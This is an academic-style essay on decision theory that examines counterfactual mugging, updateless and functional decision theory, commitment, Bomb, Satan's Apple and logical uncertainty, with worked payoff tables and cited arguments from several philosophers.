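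The two extensions differ on whether the agent should see the doctor. Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent is sure to meet a kitten, that half of all people have the parasite, and that 80% of infected people and 20% of healthy people would pet the kitten. A policy-evidential agent treats his plan not to pet the kitten as evidence before he meets it, so his credence that he is infected falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and seeing the doctor becomes less attractive. An action-evidential agent does not update on this plan until he meets the kitten. In Everitt and colleagues' version of the problem, the action-evidential agent sees the doctor and the policy-evidential agent does not.

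CDT has only one extension of this kind. Setting a later act gives the agent no evidence about anything earlier, so it makes no difference whether she sets the next act or all her planned acts. Updateless CDT still differs from CDT because its agent sets the policy that the predictor examines, whereas Everitt and colleagues have the agent set her future acts one by one, after the predictor has examined her.

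Both forms of sequential EDT still condition on everything the agent has seen, so, as Everitt and colleagues point out, both kinds of agent would turn down a free look inside Newcomb's opaque box. In counterfactual mugging, the same conditioning would lead both to refuse to pay after the coin lands tails. A policy-evidential agent treats his future plans as evidence about branches that are still possible, but he has already ruled out the branch in which paying would have helped.

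### Who gains from being updateless

Demski distinguishes two kinds of problem in which updateless reasoning seems to do better. In "all-upside" problems, the updateless agent gains in the situation she is actually in. In "mixed-upside" problems, such as counterfactual mugging, the gains go to other possible selves whom she no longer believes to be real.

His example of an all-upside problem is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The agent can work out exactly what the predictor forecast, while the predictor can only reason about the agent in general terms. If the agent works out the forecast first and treats it as settled, she will take both boxes whatever the forecast is. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the opaque box empty. If she instead decides, before working out the forecast, to take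 only the opaque box, and the predictor can foresee that too, she gets the million. Given her credences when she makes this decision, she expects it to make her richer.

In counterfactual mugging, the agent already knows that the coin landed tails, so by her current credences paying can only make her poorer. The $4,950 value of paying depends on a prior probability that she no longer believes. A theory could therefore recommend updateless reasoning in all-upside problems but not here. Demski thinks such theories are possible, and that the two kinds of problem may call for different methods. UDT recommends paying after tails, but it may not get the million in Agent Simulates Predictor. It stops the agent from updating on observations but not on mathematical facts, so with enough computing power she can calculate the forecast and treat it as settled.

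Parfit's hitchhiker does not fit neatly into either group. The person who pays the driver is the person whose life was saved, so she gets the benefit in the branch that actually happens, but by the time she pays, she can't lose it. The policy is all gain by her credences in the desert, but at the cash machine, the only people who could still gain from it are possible selves whom the driver has not yet picked up.

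Mixed-upside problems can arise without a coin-tossing predictor. *Embedded Agency* describes a card game equivalent to counterfactual mugging. In one version, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability, p, that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob cannot see her face, but he is good at working out how she plays.

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
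|---|---|---|---|
| Show low cards only | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Never show the card | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

If Alice shows only low cards, Bob can infer from her silence that the card is high. If she never shows her card, he can only give a probability of 0.5. Under UDT, she therefore keeps even a low card hidden. When she draws a low card, hiding it costs her 25 cents, and only the Alice who would have drawn a high card is better off.

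## Whether branches that did not happen should count

An agent who has seen tails in counterfactual mugging is in a similar position to a card player who hides a low card. If she pays the $100, only the person she would have been after heads gains. People who think she should pay often point out that a refuser would have missed $10,000 if the coin had landed heads. She can accept this and still refuse, because she thinks money missed in a branch that did not happen is irrelevant to what she should do now, so repeating the amount doesn't answer her objection.

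She might pay because she cares about the heads branch for its own sake, but that reason applies only to people who share the desire. She might also pay as a hedge against being wrong about decision theory. Suppose she gives a credence of 1/50 to paying being worth $4,950 to her, and 49/50 to its being worth −$100. Paying then has an average value of $99 − $98 = $1. This assumes that the two theories' figures are comparable, and even if they are, hedging gives her no reason to think that the theory in favour of paying is true.

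### What she would have committed to

The most common argument for paying is that she would have committed to it before the toss if she could have. It seems odd that a rational agent should need a contract with a penalty clause to follow a policy she already thinks best, so perhaps she should follow it without the contract.

But she made no such commitment. This doesn't matter in Newcomb's problem, where someone who takes one box without having promised to will probably still find the million, because the predictor foresaw her choice. After tails, paying as though she had promised to gets her nothing. If she refuses, she learns that she was never committed to paying, and she keeps her $100.

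A commitment can also be worth making even if honouring it would be irrational. Suppose a billionaire offers $1 million to anyone who takes a pill that makes them believe seven is even. Taking the pill may be sensible, but the belief will still be false. Similarly, a reward for being disposed to pay after tails does not show that paying after tails is rational.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, defend this separation with a puzzle called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he finishes within a fixed period. She may eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she must leave the Garden of Eden. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns utilities to the pieces and the penalty. The first piece is half the apple and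 has utility 1/2, the second is a quarter and has utility 1/4, and so on. Leaving the Garden has utility −10.

Eve believes that taking one piece will not affect which others she takes. If she is going to take infinitely many others, she will have to leave anyway, so she may as well have this piece too. If she is going to take only finitely many others, one more will do no harm. She is therefore better off taking each piece, whichever others she takes. But taking them all gives her a total utility of 1 − 10 = −9, as she can foresee.

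If Eve could bind herself at the start to taking the first million pieces and no others, she would eat almost the whole apple and stay in the Garden. Planning to stop there would not help, because she would still be better off taking the next piece when Satan offered it. Arntzenius and colleagues think that Eve is rational throughout. They say people in such situations are punished "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". They compare her to a series of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 cannot influence the others, so she should recommend taking piece 37. None of the advisers has made a mistake, even though Eve would have been better off if they had all said no.

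This defence works better for counterfactual mugging than for the case it was designed for. Eve ends up worse off than if she had refused every piece, and she knows it, whereas an agent who refuses to pay after tails ends up $100 better off than if she had paid. Someone who thinks Eve must have made a mistake could still think the refuser did nothing wrong.

### Whether inability to bind is an excuse

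Meacham rejects the defence even for Eve. It relies on what Meacham calls the Binding Principle, according to which a counterintuitive result counts against a decision theory only if it also arises for agents who can bind themselves. Meacham objects that an agent who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem. Eve's success in that problem would not make her ruin in this one easier to accept. Omniscience would help her too, but nobody thinks that fact excuses a decision theory's bad results for people who are not omniscient.

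The principle would also be awkward for the causalists who proposed it. Before the predictor told her whether she would win, an evidentialist who could bind herself would commit to betting on the Yankees. The principle would therefore excuse her losses on the baseball bets, an example that Arntzenius himself later used against EDT. It would also excuse her poor results with two transparent boxes. But it would not help a causalist in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made its forecast before she was born, because she would see no benefit in binding herself to one box. The argument from average winnings would then count against CDT, while the best-known counterexamples would no longer count against EDT.

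The principle would help causalists in other cases. Meacham describes a variant of Death in Damascus in which the man is in the desert, an hour's walk from both Damascus and Aleppo, five hours before nightfall. Jackals will eat him if he is still outside by then. As he walks towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there, so he turns back towards the other. If he follows CDT, he walks back and forth for about four hours, tired and thirsty, until he has to go to the nearer city. He would avoid all this if he could bind himself to one city at the start. Meacham thinks the man's wasted afternoon still counts against CDT, because he can't bind himself.

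Meacham finds plausible a weaker principle, that a bad result is not a fault in any particular decision theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. But this principle does not excuse the theories that lead to Eve's ruin, because she would avoid it by following others, including one that Meacham constructs.

### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

Meacham's cohesive decision theory tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do. It evaluates comprehensive strategies. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, where a decision problem consists of her credences, her utilities and the acts available to her. The value of a strategy S is

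Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w).

Here w is a possible world, iu(w) is the utility the agent initially gave w, and ic(w : S) is her initial credence in w on the supposition that she follows strategy S. An evidentialist treats this supposition as learning that the agent follows S, and a causalist treats it as setting her strategy to S. The agent finds a strategy with the highest value and performs the act it assigns to the problem she now faces.

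Under Meacham's cohesive decision theory, an agent in counterfactual mugging whose initial credence in heads is 0.5 should pay after tails, even if she had never heard of the game before the toss. In Satan's Apple, Eve may stop after a large number of pieces. No number is best, so Meacham allows any that is close enough to the upper limit. Unlike McClennen's theory, cohesive decision theory does not require the agent to have made a plan beforehand.

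The theory closely resembles UDT, which Dai had presented a year earlier. Its advantage over FDT is that it doesn't need an account of what would change if a mathematical function had a different output.

Several people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial credences when she now has better ones. Meacham replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by her current credences, the question assumes that Meacham's theory is false. The theory also lets her acts depend on what she has learned, as UDT does. Meacham says people should believe the theory because it gives intuitively correct advice.

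This reply is fair, but it means that the theory has to be judged by its verdicts, and Meacham admits that some are counterintuitive. The evidential version recommends leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are transparent. Meacham also describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes there. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory advises her to go. That would be good advice if she could bind herself to the whole strategy, but she can't, and she will probably go and then drink. Counterfactual mugging does not have this difficulty, because once the agent has paid, there is nothing left to carry out.

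### Theories that recommend their own replacement

A related argument is that a decision theory should not recommend that people stop following it. Meacham, developing an idea of Skyrms's, calls a theory self-recommending if the strategies its followers carry out are among those it ranks highest. EDT fails this test in counterfactual mugging because, before the toss, an evidentialist would replace EDT with a theory that recommends paying if she could. A causalist would replace CDT in the same way if the predictor had not yet examined her.

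A decision theory can recommend its own replacement without being defective. Suppose an agent knows that a coin landed heads but will forget this before she can bet on it. EDT ranks always betting on heads above following EDT after she forgets, but only because she will have less information then. The same can happen if she expects her desires to change or expects to break the theory's rules. Meacham therefore limits the test to agents who will update their credences in the normal way, keep the same utilities and almost certainly follow the theory. The agent in counterfactual mugging can meet all these conditions, so none of these explanations applies to her.

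In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill takes a different approach and evaluates acts and dispositions separately. Under what he calls global CDT, the right act and the right disposition are each the one with the best expected effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, defecting can be the right act even though it is right to be disposed to cooperate, because other people may recognise and reward cooperators. Similarly, being disposed to pay could be best before the toss even if refusing is best after tails. These verdicts don't contradict each other, but MacAskill has to accept that someone with the right disposition will sometimes do the wrong thing.

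Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points out that the best theory for an engineer to build into an agent depends on the agent's environment, since someone there might punish agents that follow FDT. The predictor in counterfactual mugging meets Greene's condition for a fair test, because it responds only to what the agent would do. But it is still rewarding a disposition, even if it does so fairly, so MacAskill's distinction still applies.

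The argument also has a gap when the agent has already seen tails. She has good reason to adopt a theory that will make her pay in future games of this kind, since each is worth $4,950 to her, but this gives her no reason to pay today. By her present credences, the best replacement for EDT would have her keep the $100 now and start paying tomorrow. A defender can avoid this result only by judging the replacement from a standpoint before today's toss, but whether that standpoint should govern her choice is the point in dispute.

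### Alice, Bob and Clare

The blog post *You're Not One "You"* explains this disagreement by dividing the agent into several people. It starts with a smaller version of counterfactual mugging, in which a player receives $2 after heads if the predictor expects her to pay $1 after tails. It then replaces the player with three people. Alice accepts the game before the toss, Bob receives $2 after heads if the predictor expects Clare to pay, and Clare decides after tails whether to pay $1. Alice cares equally about Bob and Clare, who each care only about themselves.

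| | What this person knows about the coin | Value of having Clare pay after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Not yet tossed | 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 |
| Bob | Heads | $2 |
| Clare | Tails | −$1 |

Alice and Bob both want Clare to be someone who pays, and Clare would rather not. Nobody would call Clare irrational for refusing, or be surprised if Alice tried to make her sign a contract. The post's author thinks the single player is in the same situation. Before the toss, she cares about all her possible later selves, but after tails, she cares only about those who have seen tails. Because her earlier and later selves want different things, the earlier one can use precommitment to control the later one.

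If so, defenders of FDT argue in a circle when they say that its followers do better on average. The average of $0.50 is Alice's figure, but Clare's is −$1, and by that measure people who refuse do better. The average supports paying only if one already thinks that Alice's view should govern Clare's act. The author adds that an evidentialist who judges by Clare's figure also argues in a circle, and doubts that decision theory has any neutral way to choose between the two figures.

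Alice and Clare disagree because one of them has seen the coin, whereas the voters in Briggs's model disagreed because they had chosen different acts.

The comparison with three strangers may prejudge the question. Clare does not care about Bob at all, but the player after tails may still have every desire she had before the toss, and may value receiving $2 after heads just as much. If so, only her credence in heads has changed, and it is misleading to say that she and her earlier self want different things.

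Describing the change as new information does not settle the matter either. People usually want their later selves to act on what they learn, for example by cancelling a picnic if it rains. Clare knows everything Alice knew and also how the coin landed, which seems to favour letting her decide. But Alice foresaw that Clare might learn this and planned for her to pay in that case, so learning what the other knows would not change either one's mind.

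### A request on both sides of the coin

A variant called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma seems at first to settle the dispute. In it, a perfect predictor asks the agent for $100 however the coin lands, and pays her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Result after heads | Result after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
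| Never pay | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only after tails | $10,000 | −$100 |

Someone who always pays gains $9,900 whichever side comes up, and someone who never pays gets nothing. Suppose the agent sees heads and reasons that what she would have done after tails no longer matters. She treats the prediction as settled and refuses to pay, but she gets nothing because she would have reasoned the same way after tails. Clare and Alice both want the agent to always pay rather than never pay.

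One of the problem's creators, commenting on *You're Not One "You"*, sees it as a limit on how far we can treat the agents in different branches as unconnected. That seems right, because what an agent would have done in a branch that did not happen can affect how much money she gets in the branch that did.

But this does not show that she should pay in counterfactual mugging, because in the new problem the payer receives her reward in the real branch. An evidentialist can therefore recommend paying in the new problem without caring about the other branch. Let s be the agent's credence that she would have made the same choice if the coin had landed the other way. Paying is worth 10,000 × s − 100 dollars and refusing is worth 10,000 × (1 − s) dollars, so she should pay if s is above 0.505. The case is like a twin prisoner's dilemma in which her twin is the person she would have been after the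 other result. That person would have used the same reasoning, so s is probably close to 1.

This evidential link may be weaker if the predictor asks for $200 after tails and $100 after heads. People who always pay still gain $9,900 after heads and $9,800 after tails. But an agent who would pay the smaller sum might not pay the larger one, so s could be lower. If s fell below the threshold, an evidentialist would refuse, while someone who compared whole policies would still pay. This gives an agent a selfish reason to think about policies before she sees the coin, but no reason to give up money for a branch whose winnings she can never receive.

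### A bomb in plain sight

An agent who pays in counterfactual mugging loses only $100, which may make paying seem more acceptable than it is. MacAskill raises the stakes in an example called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and she will burn to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to predict her choice. It put a bomb in the left box if it expected her to take the right one, and otherwise left both boxes empty. Its error rate was one in a trillion trillion. It left a note saying that it expected her to take the right box.

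In MacAskill's Bomb problem, an agent must take either a left-hand box, which she can see contains a bomb, or an empty right-hand box, which costs $100. She is the last person in the universe, has a happy life and will never face another predictor. EDT and CDT both recommend paying for the right-hand box. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking the box with the bomb.

The advice comes from comparing policies for what to do if she sees the bomb. Let D be how bad burning to death would be for her, measured in money.

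| Policy on seeing the bomb | If the predictor is right | If the predictor is wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the left-hand box | No bomb, no cost | She burns to death | D ÷ 10²⁴ |
| Take the right-hand box | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Taking the left-hand box is the better policy if D ÷ 10²⁴ is less than $100, so D must be less than $10²⁶. This requires only that she would run a one in a trillion trillion risk of death to save $100, even if no amount of money would persuade her to accept certain death. Most people run much greater risks to save less, for example by driving to a cheaper shop.

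The calculation assumes that the simulated agent also saw a bomb. If it instead saw an empty left-hand box, the prediction does not depend on how the real agent would react to a bomb. The best policy is to take the left-hand box if it is empty and the right-hand box if the left-hand one contains a bomb. A commenter on MacAskill's post points out that UDT gives the sensible answer in this version.

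In the version where the simulation sees the bomb, taking the bomb looks absurd, even though the policy may be excellent. The agent can see that the predictor expected her to pay, so taking the bomb would only prove it wrong. MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain what state she is in and what each option would give her should choose the option with the highest utility. He adds that a similar principle could cover agents who are almost certain. He finds the advice to take the bomb worse than the most implausible advice of EDT or CDT.

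Before MacAskill published Bomb, Schwarz had called FDT's recommendations "insane" in other cases. In one of them, a blackmailer demands $1 from an agent and will otherwise reveal a secret that would ruin her. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, so people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed, and FDT recommends refusing. Schwarz replies that the agent is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. He thinks that how a situation arose is generally irrelevant to what one should do in it.

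FDT's advice about the blackmailer depends on how accurate the predictions are. Suppose the blackmailer demands $1 to keep a secret whose exposure would cost the agent $100,000. If he threatens payers with probability a and refusers with probability b, paying costs an average of a dollars and refusing costs an average of 100,000 × b dollars. Refusing is the better policy only if he is more than 100,000 times as likely to threaten payers as refusers. If he is less accurate than that, FDT recommends paying. FDT therefore recommends ruin less often than it might seem to, but Schwarz's objection concerns the cases where it does.

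Schwarz also imagines a woman who is sure that having children would make her miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, she would probably not exist, and she would rather exist miserably than not exist. FDT therefore recommends that she have children, even though she already exists. Some commenters object that her father cannot have faced exactly the same choice, since that would require him to have had the same worry about his own father. Schwarz answers that the woman only needs reason to believe that he did.

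### Replies to Bomb

Some defenses of FDT, such as *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, appeal to the subjunctive dependence between the agent and the predictor. In Bomb, an agent whose procedure returns "left" will almost always find no bomb. That explains why the policy is good, but the bomb this agent sees is there whatever she chooses, and if she takes the left-hand box, the dependence has failed in her case.

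In the discussion under MacAskill's post, Demski defends the advice to take the left-hand box in Bomb. He thinks a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and that we should judge their policies by the probabilities of that process. Nearly everyone with a policy of taking the left-hand box never sees a bomb and saves $100, so the policy is optimal by the probabilities that define the problem.

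MacAskill objects that judging choices by earlier probabilities leads to silly ones. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and now knows she prefers hummus. MacAskill says that, by her earlier probabilities, she should choose avocado. Demski correctly answers that the best policy by those probabilities is to choose whichever filling she turns out to prefer. As with Dai's urn, the earlier and later standpoints lead to the same choice here, so the example is too easy to test the theory. In Bomb, they lead to different choices, and Demski simply judges from the earlier standpoint.

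Another commenter thinks the objection has some force for human beings because they are selfish in a way that UDT cannot represent. If the simulation also sees a bomb, an agent who sees one cannot tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. If she cared only about herself, she would take the right-hand box, because her choice cannot harm her if she is the simulation and could kill her if she is real. UDT assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me", so it makes her care about the real person even if she is the simulation. On this view, Bomb shows only that UDT is unsuitable for agents with certain desires.

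Defenders also point out that Guaranteed Payoffs rules out paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, because the agent gains nothing by paying once she has arrived. Anyone who thinks she should pay must either reject the principle or add something to her payoffs, such as gratitude or the value of keeping a promise. This is a good reply to someone who would pay out of pure self-interest, but MacAskill can consistently say that she should be disposed to pay and that paying is wrong.

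### Commitment instead of rational choice

A 2026 proposal keeps the advice to take the bomb but drops the claim that doing so is rational. It treats theories such as FDT and UDT as theories of commitment. Everyone agrees that some commitments are worth making, so the proposal recommends making one general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Decision theory would then describe which choices are rational, while commitment theory would describe how to make one's later self act against them when that is beneficial.

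Someone who had made this commitment would pay the driver, pay after tails and take the bomb. She could regard taking the bomb as loyalty to her earlier self and still admit that it is terrible for her. This makes her behaviour easier to understand, like that of a soldier who keeps a fatal promise. This view also brings defenders of FDT close to Arntzenius and colleagues, who always agreed that the ability to bind oneself is valuable, and to MacAskill, who agrees that the best disposition can produce a bad act.

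A person may not be able to make such a commitment just by deciding to. Eve's plan to stop after a million pieces failed because she could change her mind and had a good reason to, and an agent facing a bomb has a much better reason. According to the proposal, resolutions do change people. Someone who resolves at night to get up early sometimes does so even if she does not feel like it in the morning. Whether a resolution could also make her take a bomb is a psychological question that the proposal leaves open.

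From a causalist's standpoint, even a perfectly firm commitment can help only if she makes it before the predictor has finished examining her. If she has made no commitment and first considers the matter with the bomb in front of her, committing to the left-hand box now would only get her killed. She therefore has no reason to do it, although FDT would still recommend that box.

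## Which earlier beliefs the policy should be judged by

The advice to take the bomb and the advice to pay after tails both depend on an average over branches, which nobody can calculate without first giving each branch a probability. In counterfactual mugging, let h be the agent's probability for heads before the toss. If the predictor is perfect, refusing is worth nothing and paying is worth

10,000 × h − 100 × (1 − h) dollars.

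Paying is therefore the better policy only if 10,000 × h is greater than 100 × (1 − h), which is true when h is above about 0.0099.

The predictor could replace the fair coin, for which h = 0.5 seems inevitable, with an event that has no agreed chance, such as a horse race. Suppose Anna thought beforehand that a certain horse had an even chance of winning, while Ben gave it 1 chance in 200. The horse loses, both read the result, and the predictor asks each of them for $100. They now have the same evidence and agree about everything that matters in the game. But by the earlier beliefs, which both have given up, paying is worth $4,950 to Anna and −$49.50 to Ben, so under UDT she should pay and he should refuse.

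A defender of UDT could require the earlier beliefs to be reasonable, but would still have to say which earlier standpoint to use. In Nesov's story, the agent first hears of the game after the toss, so she could already learn the result when she learned the rules. The figure of 0.5 comes from an imaginary standpoint in which she knows the rules but can't learn the result. If she instead used a standpoint she once really had, such as her childhood one, she might have to follow a religion she has since rejected. If she went back to before she knew anything, she would have to consider every world she might have been born into.

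### Lizards and forgotten desires

Those other worlds can change the verdict. Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, imagines an agent who starts out thinking that she may live on Earth or in a world of lizards. The lizards reward anyone whose policy on Earth would be to refuse to pay the predictor. Suppose her prior probability for the lizard world is 1% and the reward is $1,000,000. Refusing is then worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, and paying is worth 0.99 × $4,950, or about $4,900. Under UDT she should refuse, even if a lifetime on Earth has convinced her that no such lizards exist. The usual verdict on counterfactual mugging therefore depends on her prior containing nothing like this.

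A commenter objected that agents who update can have the same trouble. Someone might start out confident that a god rewards people after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. Demski answered that evidence can at least lower that person's credence in the god, whereas under UDT only the probability initially assigned to the lizards counts.

As the agent goes back to earlier beliefs, it also becomes less clear what she should maximise. If she has forgotten who she is, she may not know what she values either. If she uses her present desires, she has to remember them while forgetting the experiences that gave them to her. She could instead choose a policy for every set of desires she might turn out to have, but she would then need to weigh one possible self's gain against another's loss, and there is no agreed scale for this.

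### A coin made of arithmetic

Suppose the predictor replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, treating even as tails and odd as heads. The digit is 8, but an agent who hasn't calculated it could reasonably treat even and odd as equally likely, so paying still seems to be worth $4,950. Unlike a coin landing heads, however, this digit being odd is as impossible as 2 + 2 equaling 5.

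Commenters on the LessWrong post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* disagree about whether a probability of 0.5 makes sense here. By the ordinary laws of probability, anything that follows from certain premises is certain. Someone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic should therefore give "the digit is odd" a probability of 0. The usual defence of 0.5 is that she has not yet drawn that conclusion, and her credences describe only what she has worked out. On this view, 0.5 is a sensible betting rate for someone with limited time.

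But then she assigns 0.5 only at a particular stage of her ignorance. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, which reports discussions at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that an agent who can't compute the digit should agree to pay. An agent who sees the answer as quickly as she sees that 1 = 1 would never have committed to paying, because she would always have known that she was going to lose. We could invent an earlier standpoint for her by pretending that she is worse at arithmetic, but the problem doesn't determine how much worse.

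The original post describes the problem with ignoring this difference. If an agent treats unknown digits like coin tosses and wants to honour every commitment she would once have made, she must care about the impossible world forever. She would have to accept bargains that benefit her counterpart there even after the calculation had become trivial to her.

If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have had to work out what she would do after checking the digit and finding it even, although a correct check would have shown it to be odd. The predictor could instead simulate her being told falsely that the digit is even, with no chance to check. Another suggestion in the discussion is to compare the lengths of proofs. A false premise implies everything, so "if the digit is even, she pays" and "if the digit is even, she refuses" would both have proofs, and the predictor could go by the statement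 with the shorter proof. This works badly if there is a very short proof that the digit is odd, since that proof would support both statements whether or not she is disposed to pay. Schwarz makes a similar complaint about the mathematical falsehoods that FDT has agents suppose.

These difficulties go away if the predictor first tosses a coin to decide whether to ask for money when the digit is even or when it is odd. An agent who knows every digit of pi could still have been uncertain about that toss. But the probability then comes from the coin, so the digit no longer matters.

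In Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, an agent who wants only paperclips controls a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If a certain digit of pi had been different, an agent who wants only staples would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The staple-lover asks the paperclip-lover to hand over control. Before either knew the digit, both would have welcomed a deal to swap control, because it would have given each a 50% chance of 10²⁰ of what they wanted instead of a 50% chance of 10¹⁰. Now that the digit is known, the paperclip-lover would be giving up all her paperclips in return for a gain in a world she knows is impossible.

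Dai thinks ordinary bargainers face a version of this choice. Two parties who want an AI to serve them both could agree now on how much weight to give each one's desires, though mathematical facts they learn later will probably make those weights look wrong. They could also wait until they know more, or even bargain as if they knew less than they do.

### Committing before learning

In games between several agents, an updateless agent can have a reason to decide before she learns much about the others. In Chicken, for example, two players each insist or yield. Suppose that if one insists and the other yields, the one who insists gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both yield, each gets 5, and if both insist, each gets −20.

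A player who waits to see what the other does, and yields to anyone who insists, gives the other a reason to insist. She may therefore prefer to commit first. Let q be her early credence that the other player will yield. Insisting is worth 10 × q − 20 × (1 − q) and yielding is worth 5 × q, so insisting is better if q is above 0.8. If both players start with q = 0.9 and immediately commit to insisting, each expects 7 but gets −20. Thinking longer might have prevented this, but each player fears that thinking about the other will make her the one who yields.

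*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Martín Soto, 2024) argues against relying on updatelessness to keep very advanced AI systems from conflict. An agent who lets her acts depend on new information can respond well to it, but others may exploit that dependence, which Soto calls a fundamental trade-off. Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because she can learn anything without harm by reacting as her earlier self would have wanted.

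A variant of the smaller counterfactual mugging, with its $1 payment and $2 prize, supports Yudkowsky on this point. The variant adds a light that is equally likely to be on or off before the toss. The coin lands heads with 75% probability if the light is on and 25% if it is off.

| Policy after tails | Average if the light is on | Average if the light is off | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $1.25 | −$0.25 | $0.50 |
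| Pay only if the light was on | $1.25 | $0 | $0.625 |

The agent does better by using what she sees of the light, although she still ignores how the coin landed. This assumes that the predictor works out what she would have done after tails with the light as it really was. If it always assumed the light was off, she would have to be willing to pay with the light off to win any prize.

So she needs to know in advance which information is safe to use. Soto accepted Yudkowsky's description of updatelessness but replied that it describes the problem. No rule independent of an agent's beliefs determines which acts should depend on which information. Agents with different priors will disagree about this, and they may then fail to cooperate even if each follows UDT perfectly. Yudkowsky is right that UDT doesn't require ignorance, but his reply doesn't help the two players in Chicken, who lost because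 of what they believed before they had learned anything.

Dai has also come to doubt UDT, later writing that he was not sure whether it was even on the right track, though he thought it had revealed problems that few people had noticed. One is that the race to commit can take place within the players' reasoning, before either acts. Another is UDT's trouble with selfish desires, which also came up in the discussion of Bomb. UDT also assumes that the agent knows her own program exactly, which no human does.

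### Updating on some things but not others

Several proposals fall between UDT and ordinary updating. One, suggested by a commenter on Soto's post, is to update on calculations but not on observations. Such an agent would pay when the predictor used a coin and refuse when it used a digit of pi that she had calculated. She would never have a reason to avoid thinking, so two such players would not rush into commitments for fear of what they might work out. Soto doubts that calculation and observation can be sharply separated. He also points out that other agents could still gain by committing before doing their calculations.

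Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* has the agent choose a policy at an early stage of her reasoning and apply it to whatever she works out later. She has not yet calculated the predictor's forecast at that stage, so she can still treat it as depending on her choice and win the million in Agent Simulates Predictor. The method requires someone to set the length of the early stage, which must be long enough for her to choose a good policy but end before she learns the forecast.

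*Open-minded updatelessness* deals with possibilities that the agent had not thought of when she made a commitment. When she becomes aware of one, she revises her prior to include it and uses the new prior to reconsider the commitment. For example, a player in Chicken might have committed to insisting without imagining that her opponent could be a machine built to insist. She could drop the commitment once this occurred to her. But the policy she chose would still depend on her prior.

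Demski asks how long an agent should keep acting on a prior. In his example, the predictor returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have brought $10,000 every week instead. If utility is proportional to money, every visit is like the first under UDT, so the agent should pay forever. Demski considers, but doesn't fully endorse, requiring an agent to eventually act on each fact she learns. An agent who met this requirement would stop paying at some point.

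He also sketches a way to decide when, by treating the two branches as parties to a bargain. Suppose the predictor comes five times and the agent starts with $500. She chooses the number of payments that maximises the product of her final wealth in the two branches.

| Payments | Final wealth after heads | Final wealth after tails | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 | $500 |
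| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 | $5,450 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 | $10,400 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 | $15,350 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 | $20,300 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 | $25,250 |

The product is highest if she pays twice. This protects her from ruin in the tails branch, but by her beliefs before the toss, it leaves her $14,850 worse off on average than always paying. Demski calls the calculation a toy, and it does not explain why her self in the tails branch, who gains nothing by paying, would agree to any bargain.

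A simpler compromise is to care less about an excluded branch without ignoring it completely. After tails, the agent multiplies the value of the heads branch by a weight, w, between 0 and 1. If the prize after heads is X dollars, paying is worth

0.5 × w × X − 0.5 × 100,

so she pays if X is greater than 100 ÷ w. The table uses w = 0.1.

| Prize after heads | Value of paying, before the toss | Value of paying, after tails | Verdict after tails |
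|---|---|---|---|
| $101 | $0.50 | −$44.95 | Refuse |
| $500 | $200 | −$25 | Refuse |
| $10,000 | $4,950 | $450 | Pay |

The compromise gives up the main advantage of each side, though many people would probably find its verdicts more comfortable than those of UDT, which recommends paying in all three games. If the prize is between $100 and $1,000, the agent refuses to pay after tails, although she would have committed to paying before the toss. For a $500 prize, she would have paid up to $200 for a contract that bound her. If the prize is above $1,000, she pays $100 that she could certainly have kept, which violates MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs. The compromise also doesn't avoid the question of which prior to use, since after a fair toss a weight of 0.1 leads to the same verdicts as UDT with a prior probability of 1/11 for heads.

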